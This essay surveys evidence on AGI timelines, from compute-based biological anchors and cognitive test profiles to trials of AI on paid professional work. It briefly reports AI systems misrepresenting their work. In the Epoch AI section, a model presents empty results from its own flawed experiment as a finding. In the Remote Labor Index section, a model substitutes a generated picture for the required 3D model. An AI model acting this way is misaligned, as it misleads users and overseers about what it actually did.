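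Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, passed the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁴ in 2022. By 2026, the leading models had passed Cotra's median of 10²⁸ for that anchor, though only after the adjustment for algorithms. No AI has yet had an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so a lifetime's worth of computation was evidently not enough with the methods developers used. This barely changes the forecast, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5%. Sharing that 5% among the other possibilities in proportion to their weights raises the neural network anchors' total from 65% to 68%.

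The next anchor, at 10³², requires a thousand times as much computation as the 2026 models. At the recent growth rate, developers would reach it in about three years, the middle neural network anchor in just over five, and the largest neural network anchor in about eight. The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹, would take nearly twelve. The twelve-year figure is unrealistic because spending on hardware would have to keep growing 2.5-fold a year until it was more than 40,000 times its present level.

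Cotra's effective horizon length describes how quickly feedback arrives during training, whereas METR measures the work a finished model can do. This difference weakens Alexander's argument that METR's results rule out the shortest feedback horizons because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. Pretraining gives feedback after every token, and models trained this way and then given further practice on scored tasks can now do some software jobs that take people 27 hours. That makes it less likely that learning to do long tasks always requires equally slow feedback, so the neural network anchor with the highest estimate of computing power may be too high.

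### Whether the brain can date a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, so someone who understood both in detail would see that comparing their totals is useless. Not knowing the details doesn't make the comparison any more useful.

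On this view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at that level of knowledge. Only available computing power can be charted reliably. Moravec projected in 1988 that machines would match the brain's estimated 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow. Machines reached that speed on schedule, but strong AI did not follow.

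Yudkowsky also thinks that such estimates are predictably biased, because researchers keep learning and will find methods that need less computing power than the best ones known when the estimate is made. He argues that treating this as a steady decline in the computing power needed understates the effect of new ideas. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat a Go champion in 2016. If better algorithms only halve the computing power needed every two or three years, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which Yudkowsky finds absurd.

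Comparing AI with the brain can lead to odd conclusions, as in Cotra's response to the Chinchilla findings. Training smaller models on more text meant that good models took less compute to train. But Cotra had based the size of her hypothetical model on the size of the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data, so she counted the discovery as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

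Events since 2020 partly support both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Alexander points out that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress has stayed fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, and Cotra's worst error concerned the growth of knowledge, which Yudkowsky had singled out as hard to graph. Rerunning a later version of the model with corrected growth rates gives 2030. Alexander is impressed that this matches current opinion, but the match doesn't make it a successful prediction, since current opinion could also be wrong.

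Defenders of the method claim less for it. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the specific criticisms but argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the anchors are useful for setting limits. Suppose someone knows only that transformative AI requires between 10²⁹ and 10⁴¹ FLOP with 2020 methods, and considers every power of ten in that range equally likely. If computation grows 10.7-fold a year, it covers about one of the 12 powers of ten, so the chance of reaching the requirement in the coming year is about 9%. If growth fell to 3.6-fold, the chance would be just under 5%. This is a reason to take AGI more seriously while computation is growing quickly, even though the year remains unknown.

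Both limits are uncertain. A method much better than the brain's could need far less computation than any anchor. The upper limit of 10⁴¹ is enough only if developers can repeat evolution's search, and it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals lived.

Newer forecasts still tend to use the growth in computation, but not the comparison with the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers. This estimate is based on the performance of actual machines, although it is subject to the uncertainties of those measurements. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on computation now centre on the 2030s, and they recommend that independent institutions test the models behind them as rigorously as climate models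 are tested.

### What a passed threshold changes

Training computation passed 10²⁴ FLOP because companies spent more on faster chips. They would probably have done so whether AGI was five years away or fifty, as long as the models were useful, so passing that level is very weak evidence that AGI is near.

Comparing computers with the brain weakens the objection that computers are too slow for artificial general intelligence. If a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100 days, the machines perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. That is 10,000 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain and 100 times the top of his plausible range. The objection could still hold if the brain relies on processes that Carlsmith's estimate leaves out, or if memory and the speed of moving data are the real limits. But someone who expected a long wait only because the hardware was missing should now expect a shorter one.

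The same figures don't rebut the sceptics' view that current methods learn too inefficiently. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has used about 100 times as much computation as a 32-year-old's brain. If it still can't do something that an ordinary 32-year-old can, the wrong learning method or the wrong data is a more likely explanation than too little computation. No one knows how long that will take to fix, but the hardware to use the solution widely may already exist. If a system as capable as a person ran on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the machines used for that training run could run about 10,000 copies at once.

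## Resemblance to human cognition and to brain activity

Estimates of the brain's computing power don't measure what the computation achieves. Researchers can compare machines with people more directly by testing what a system can do, such as remember last week's conversation or notice its own mistakes. They can also compare how people and machines do these things, by looking for similar internal processes or parts. A system can resemble people in what it does but not how it does it. For example, a chess program can beat a grandmaster by searching millions of positions that no person would consider.

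The cognitive definitions of AGI only require a system to match what people can do. Its method could still matter, because general intelligence might depend on some process that current AI lacks. A system that works differently from people may also make different mistakes. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes a case from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. In one 2024 study, GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of a broad set of tests. Another study from the same year found that language models did much worse when researchers reworded such tests to trip them up. The first result alone would have made the models' ability look more dependable than it was.

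### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In their 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system works. Eight of the framework's ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

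To build a profile, researchers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, so that developers can't see them or train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. Finally, the researchers would calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. For example, a system that outscores 70% of the sample on the memory tasks would be at the 70th percentile for memory.

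A score of 60% on a memory test could be excellent or terrible, and a percentile shows which by ranking it against people's scores. But percentiles don't show how far apart the scores are. If nearly everyone scores between 88% and 92%, a system that improves from 87% to 93% moves from near the bottom percentile to near the top.

Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark. They describe a system below the human median on even one faculty as having significant weaknesses, and one above the median on all ten as likely to do well in many real situations. Most people are not above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, it would be about one in eleven.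 A system slightly below the median on one faculty is therefore no less general than most people.

The framework has not yet produced evidence about how near AGI is, because the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests too public and too incomplete in their coverage to profile real systems. The largest gaps are in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and in March 2026 they announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of those five. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by one of the winners, who built a test of executive functions.

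Other researchers have measured parts of such a profile. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared language models with three groups of people who had at least a secondary education. The leading models beat all three groups on 9 of 13 cognitive functions but were behind on metacognition and self-awareness. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), the models' strongest abilities included factual memory, language and social cognition. Action planning and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, were among the weakest. Babies understand object permanence long before they can hold a conversation, so AI acquires abilities in a different order from humans.

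*GIM* (2026) found that models with high overall scores also scored high in most of its seven categories, with little specialisation. This seems to point the other way, but GIM compares models with one another, not with people. If all models share roughly the same uneven profile, the best one will lead in almost every category and still be weak, by human standards, in the same places as the rest. A forecaster who sees a new model improve in every category therefore can't assume that its profile has become more like a human's.

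### A single score from human intelligence tests

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) quantified the distance to AGI. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Each group suggests a shared underlying ability. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

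The AGI score has ten domains adapted from the broad abilities, each worth ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the body. A score of 100% counts as AGI.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
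| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Extending this line to 100% would be a mistake. Of the 30 points gained, 12 came from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. GPT-5 also has full marks in mathematics, but the assessment only covers mathematics up to calculus, so a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there.

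The score is also less standardised than an intelligence test. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, and anyone can grade a system on them by hand, so two graders may reach different totals. Burnell and colleagues list the score among earlier efforts that don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. A score of 100% means mastery of every domain, which many well-educated adults presumably don't have.

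No official score for a newer model seems to exist. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the original table. The 57% is therefore out of date. Newer models would probably score higher in some domains. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on inferring unstated rules from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that it can do this well.

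Khoja, who helped create the score, and Hiscott (2025) assessed what GPT-5 would need to gain each of its missing points. They concluded in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that ordinary research and engineering could probably close every gap except one. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for instance, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. At that pace, models would have caught up with people by mid-2026. But vision was still the models' main weakness on Humanity's First Exam that November.

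The exception was storing long-term memories, which Khoja and Hiscott thought would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. A system with full marks everywhere else would score 90%, so it would need more than half the points for storing memories to pass 95%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on when someone solves the storage problem, which had no known solution in 2025.

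### Whether strengths can offset gaps

If a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, its arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero. When the weakest score is low but not zero, the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, is even lower than the geometric mean.

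| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The arithmetic mean allows strengths to fully offset gaps, so ten more points for vocabulary make up for ten fewer for memory. With the geometric mean, doubling the score in one domain has the same effect on the overall score as doubling it in any other, and a zero in any domain makes the overall score zero.

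Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean overstates AI's general ability. Human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory. In people, very uneven abilities are usually associated with impairment. Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one percentage point above the published total, and a geometric mean of 16%. Averaging over a range of means, from harmonic to arithmetic, gives 24%.

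The 16% results mostly from how Fourati handles the zero for memory storage. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the memory score with one millionth. Using 1% instead would give 39%, though the two memory scores would be indistinguishable in practice. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to the 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are not in the same units.

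The choice of mean also changes how progress looks. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, but its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. Someone who tracked the geometric mean might see almost no progress for years and then a sudden large increase.

All these means give 100% to a system with full marks in all ten domains, so the choice of mean can't affect whether a system is AGI under this definition, only how close it appears to be. How close it really is depends on what the missing ability is for. A system with no lasting memory might translate documents perfectly but be useless as a project manager, and a single average can't show both. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reporting the whole profile of domain scores alongside the total.

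### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists usually test whether a network works like the brain by building an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from activity inside the network. For example, people might read several hundred sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers give the same sentences to a language model and record the activations in one of its layers, perhaps 1,600 numbers per sentence. They use most of the sentences to find the weighted sum of those numbers that best matches the response at each point in the brain. They then use these weights to predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses.

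Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation below 1 with them. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. If two recordings of the same person reading the same sentences have a correlation of 0.25, a perfect model would have a correlation of √0.25 = 0.5 with either of them. A model that achieves 0.4 reaches 80% of this ceiling and accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the explainable variation.

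In an influential early study from 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed monkeys 5,760 images of objects and recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps recognise objects. A network optimised to recognise objects, with no training on brain data, explained 48.5% of the explainable variation in the recordings. Networks that were better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neurons' responses better. This suggested that machines might become more like brains as a side effect of becoming more capable.

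Martin Schrimpf and colleagues extended the idea to language in 2021. They tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of human brain recordings, and the best model, GPT-2 XL, came close to 100% of the noise ceiling on two of them. They defined the ceiling by how well other people's brain activity predicts a given person's. For the main set of brain scans, that was a correlation of only about 0.32, so even a score of 100% left about 90% of the variation in the recorded signal unexplained.

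Researchers have since reached different conclusions about whether more capable models are more like the brain. Richard Antonello and colleagues (2023) used language models to predict the brain activity of three people listening to stories, and accuracy rose by about 15% as the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. But larger models also have more activations, which give the regression used to predict brain activity more inputs. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) controlled for this and found that model size did not reliably predict the fit to brain activity. They also tested eight sizes of model at 34 points during training. The fit to the brain's language areas improved along with the models' grasp of grammar and then levelled off, while the models' reasoning and knowledge of the world kept improving.

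Much of the fit may also come from the timing of the recordings rather than from language processing. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three sets of recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as a training sentence. Brain scans drift slowly, which makes responses recorded close together look alike whatever the person is reading. A feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the scans better than the language models did, and accounted for most of the variation the models had predicted.

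Untrained language models had done surprisingly well in earlier work, which some researchers took as a sign that their architecture was brain-like. Feghhi's team then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. In the main set of scans, untrained models explained nothing beyond the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. Those two features and the meanings of individual words also accounted for most of the trained models' success. The models' representations of context and sentence structure added only a little.

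Even a close fit to the brain's language areas would be a poor sign of general intelligence. Musser explains that language is a separate faculty in people. Some people whom brain damage leaves unable to speak or understand words can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such separation, so mastering language gives them much broader abilities. If he is right, language models differ from the brain in this respect.

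GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, already scored close to the ceiling, although its text often became incoherent within a page. A high score of this kind is little evidence that AGI is near, because it is about as likely if AGI is far away.

### Arguments from missing features

Many sceptics argue that general intelligence requires some feature that current AI lacks, and that nobody knows how long that feature will take to build. The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems, including continual learning, hierarchical planning, data efficiency and reliability, and asserts that language models have made no progress on any of them. Such an argument fails if current AI has the feature or if general intelligence doesn't need it.

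The second point is hard to settle because people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. Bakshi, a lawyer, tries to separate what any general intelligence needs from what people happen to have, and lists 23 requirements. One is that a system's words must be connected to the things they stand for, and not only to other words. Bakshi argues that high benchmark scores don't show that a system meets these requirements. But Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. If a system had that capacity but lacked one of the 23 features, that feature would not be a requirement. Performance across enough domains, rather than on a single benchmark, could therefore show that the list is wrong.

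The most common candidate is lasting memory. The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that AI models can't change their own weights after release, and that feeding saved text back into the prompt only imitates memory. Its example is a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, judge memory only by how well a system keeps track of information over time. They would test a system with its built-in tools if the people it is compared with get the same tools. By that standard, a robot that keeps a written log of the plants it has watered counts as remembering them, as does a forgetful gardener with a notebook.

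Notes work less well for skills. A mechanic who has learned to hear when a pump is about to fail can't write down most of that knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that relying on long prompts will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. METR's 27-hour tasks don't test this, because they come without any background to remember. A system that never learns about a project is like METR's contractors, who were many times slower than the software's maintainers.

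In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues noted that many current systems learn only during training or within a session, and that an AGI should also retain new knowledge and skills over time. The lack of such retention therefore remains a serious obstacle under the cognitive definitions, at least for skills. It matters less under an economic definition if notes and frequent retraining are good enough for most jobs, but tests lasting only a few hours can't show whether they are.

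Learning from little data may be several different abilities. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* gives examples such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours, working out the rule of an ARC-AGI puzzle from a couple of examples, and learning a new job, and asks whether these are the same skill. GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 showed that AI in 2026 has some of these abilities. But learning a game quickly is little evidence of being able to learn a new job, where feedback is slow and much of what matters is unwritten.

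Some of the other claims on the forum post's list have held up better than others. Models can finish software tasks that take people 27 hours, which requires some ability to plan, so the claim of "no progress" on planning is no longer tenable. But planning was still among the weakest abilities in the August 2026 profiles. Reliability has improved, but even the best models still failed some of the easy questions on Humanity's First Exam.

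Some researchers think general intelligence needs a global workspace, an idea that the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s to explain consciousness. On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for a small shared space. The process that wins broadcasts its information to all the others, which lets a person combine, say, a sound, a memory and a plan.

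Engineers haven't built a global workspace into language models, but a reasoning model does something similar when it writes out intermediate steps that all its later computation can use. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that language models equipped with memory and planning modules come close to having a workspace. One objection is that a true workspace holds only a few items at once, whereas a model's prompt can hold a whole book. That difference may matter for consciousness, but it matters for general intelligence only if the small capacity makes possible a task that models otherwise can't do, and nobody has yet identified one.

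## Trials of AI on paid professional work

An employer can judge whether an AI system's work is worth paying for without knowing whether the system has a global workspace. Several groups have therefore tried AI on work that people are paid to produce, such as floor plans, insurance reports and advertisements. These trials are meant to supply evidence missing from test scores, which are a poor guide to ordinary work, and from employment figures, which change only after firms have adopted AI.

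Most trials follow the same design. Working professionals supply tasks, any files the tasks require, and their own finished product (the "deliverable") for each task. An AI system makes its own version from the same instructions and files, and people who know the field compare the two. Because they judge the whole product, a trial can include work with no single right answer, like a logo. It also compares the AI's work with a professional's rather than with that of earlier models.

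### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects for *Remote Labor Index*, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients on the online marketplace Upwork. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed the index. One project was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Another was to make a 3D model of some earbuds and five animations of their features. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

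Three judges look at each project's client brief, the files, and the deliverables from the AI and the professional. The AI passes if most of the judges find that its version fulfils the brief at least as well as the professional's and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The team had tried detailed checklists first, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

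The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two judges who each rejected 97 projects in 100 at random would agree just as often. However, the team audited every deliverable that passed, which makes false passes less likely.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total, worth $1,720 out of a possible $144,000. Nearly half of all AI deliverables were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and about a sixth included corrupt or unusable files. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple data visualisation.

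The best score was still about 4% in February 2026. In July, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, reports a score of 41.3% for that model, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, a difference of one project.

Better test conditions account for some of the rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. But Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4% after a first round of improvements to the software and time limit. The July models' scores also ranged from 6.3% for GPT-5.5 to 15.8%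 for Fable 5 under similar conditions, although Fable 5 had a larger budget. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the models.

The improvement may be concentrated in certain kinds of work. Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high on the index as its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9%. In the same set of results, its score on reading charts rose from 45% to 73%, but its score on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, rose only from 61.5% to 66.1%. Most projects in the index have visual output, so a model that became much better at seeing and drawing would improve far more on the index than at office work that mainly produces text.

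Like other all-or-nothing scores, the automation rate makes progress look more sudden than it was. Mazeika and colleagues also had judges compare AI deliverables with one another, and by that measure models were already improving steadily in 2025. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI improved broadly and gradually, with little sign of abrupt jumps in a few areas. It used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks.

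In the July update, models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken people longer, and if anything slightly more often. They couldn't transcribe music, which can be quick for a professional, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons are based on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI, which holds in software but apparently not across freelance work. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of all 27-hour projects.

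### GDPval and the gap between 4% and 74%

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave a much more favourable picture of the same period. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, 30 for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote for a possible client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Experts compare a person's work with the AI's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

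By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, so it had won or tied 74%. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each win 43%, and so win or tie 57%. The model therefore did better than the experts on these tasks. At the time, the best model on the Remote Labor Index failed 96% of the projects.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
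| Source of the tasks | Mostly past freelance projects | Experts wrote them, based on their work |
| Usual output | Designs, video, audio, 3D models | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| What counts as success | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the professional's | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% |

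Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the index to longer projects and to AI's weakness with images and sound. The July finding about project length makes the second explanation more likely. They also compare a third test, APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only two hours. The best model scored 30% on it. Its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI and hid the relevant files among unrelated ones, whereas in GDPval the model gets exactly what the task requires.

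The success criteria differ too. An expert comparing two price quotes might prefer the clearer, better-organised one without noticing that it contains a wrong price, but a client who found the error would reject it. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how either test gets its judges to think like paying customers. About 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for an analysis of a period that has since ended, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

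AI judges would make such trials cheaper, but they have passed too many projects. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until its pass rate for older models matched the human one. The adjusted judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator rather than from the 3D model it was supposed to show. Catching this requires opening the model in design software, which AI judges do poorly.

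Neither test represents the whole economy. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and GDPval leaves out occupations that are mainly physical. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing fields by their share of GDP, because many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the best models. Their own test covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. That is a sensible way to find out where AI will be most useful first, but an economic definition of AGI also includes less lucrative work.

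### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research. Staff mark the output against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round, each averaging 65%. Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6.2 as "a new standard for professional work" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

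An average of 65% may mostly reflect success on the easier requirements. In October, models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the tested models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1, which had many examples of Epoch AI's style, drew a chart so crowded that its point was hard to see.

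The November models had similar faults. They reused existing ideas, stopped after their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which makes it risky to let a model decide when its work is finished. They did best on well-defined work, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The result partly depends on how Epoch AI selects tasks. It had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, no model will ever pass many of the remaining tasks. The number of tasks removed would be a better measure of progress.

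### Why doing the tasks is not doing the job

In nearly all these trials, the AI starts with a finished brief. Scale AI chose freelance projects because each is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. This makes the comparison fair, but a client has already done part of the work.

An office manager might notice, without being asked to look, that one supplier's bills keep rising. She remembers that the supplier gave a discount two years ago after a late delivery, and she gets the warehouse and the finance department to agree on what they need before she renegotiates. She is responsible if the new contract turns out badly. An AI could win every comparison at drafting contracts without having shown that it can do any of this. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management because they require dealing with clients or working in a team.

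ORGWorld, a benchmark that simulates nine-hour workdays, comes closer to testing a job. Agents have to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day were an independent trial, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time (0.696⁵).

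Even when AI can do most of a job's tasks, the share of time it saves may be much smaller than the share of tasks it can do. Suppose a job consists of 40 tasks a week that take an hour each, and AI does 36 of them, or 90%. The employee spends 20 minutes on each of the 36, explaining the task and checking the result, which takes 12 hours in total. Nine of the results are faulty and take 40 minutes each to repair, which adds 6 hours. The four tasks that AI can't do take another 4 hours, so the employee works 22 hours a week instead of 40.

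| Case | Hours the employee still works | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| AI's work needs no instruction, checking or repair | 4 | 90% |
| 20 minutes per task to instruct and check; a quarter need repair | 22 | 45% |
| The same, but only one in 20 needs repair | 17.2 | 57% |
| A quarter are faulty, and she misses three faults that later cost 6 hours each | 38 | 5% |

Cutting the error rate from one in four to one in 20 saves her less than five additional hours, because she still has to check everything. She saves more when the AI is so reliable that she can stop checking, as has begun to happen with Epoch AI's basic charts. AI could therefore improve for years with modest effects on working hours, and the effects could then grow quickly. Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these benchmarks to change jobs much as coding agents changed programming, with people spending more time planning,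 delegating and checking.

A person may also have to stay responsible for work for reasons unrelated to ability. If a client wants someone to blame when a bridge design fails, an engineer will sign the design even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. That engineer's continued employment doesn't count against AGI under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on whether AI outperforms people, but it does under the version Todd considers, which is based on whom an employer would rather hire.

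### What would be strong evidence under an economic definition

A convincing trial would test whole jobs. Researchers could draw jobs at random from the entire economy, weighted by their share of total wages, and place AI systems and new hires in them for six months. Both would have the same managers, and both would have to find their own work and learn from colleagues and mistakes. If managers who paid the full cost of either option chose to keep the AI in most of these jobs, that would be very strong evidence of AGI in the economic sense, because the result would be extremely unlikely if AI could only complete well-specified tasks.

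A score of 95% on new projects in the Remote Labor Index would be weaker evidence. It would show that AI can replace freelancers on many digital projects once a client has written the brief. Mazeika and colleagues warn that a system scoring 100% might still do worse than people at the kinds of work the index leaves out. Those include physical work, which counts toward AGI under some readings of OpenAI's charter. A trial of separate projects also can't show whether a system gets better at a job over months.

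Cost could be another obstacle. In July, the Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, while the median project had cost $200 when a freelancer did it. If the client also has to pay someone to check the AI's work, the freelancer may be cheaper.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% should still change some forecasts. In late 2025, people could reasonably cite the low score as a sign that AI was far from replacing remote workers, but anyone who gave that score much weight should give the increase similar weight. Someone who thought AI would need decades to produce acceptable commercial work would hardly have expected it to pass two-fifths of these projects 13 months later. There is much less reason to revise a long timeline that rests on the difficulty of managing people or of learning a job over several years.

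## How far AI speeds up AI research inside laboratories

AI research is only one job, and under an economic definition AGI requires far more than automating it. Forecasters give its automation special weight because it affects the speed of progress as well as showing what AI can do now. Suppose AGI requires as much further progress as researchers would make in ten years at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace once, AGI arrives in five years. If the pace then keeps doubling every year, because better AI does more of the research, AGI arrives in just over two years.

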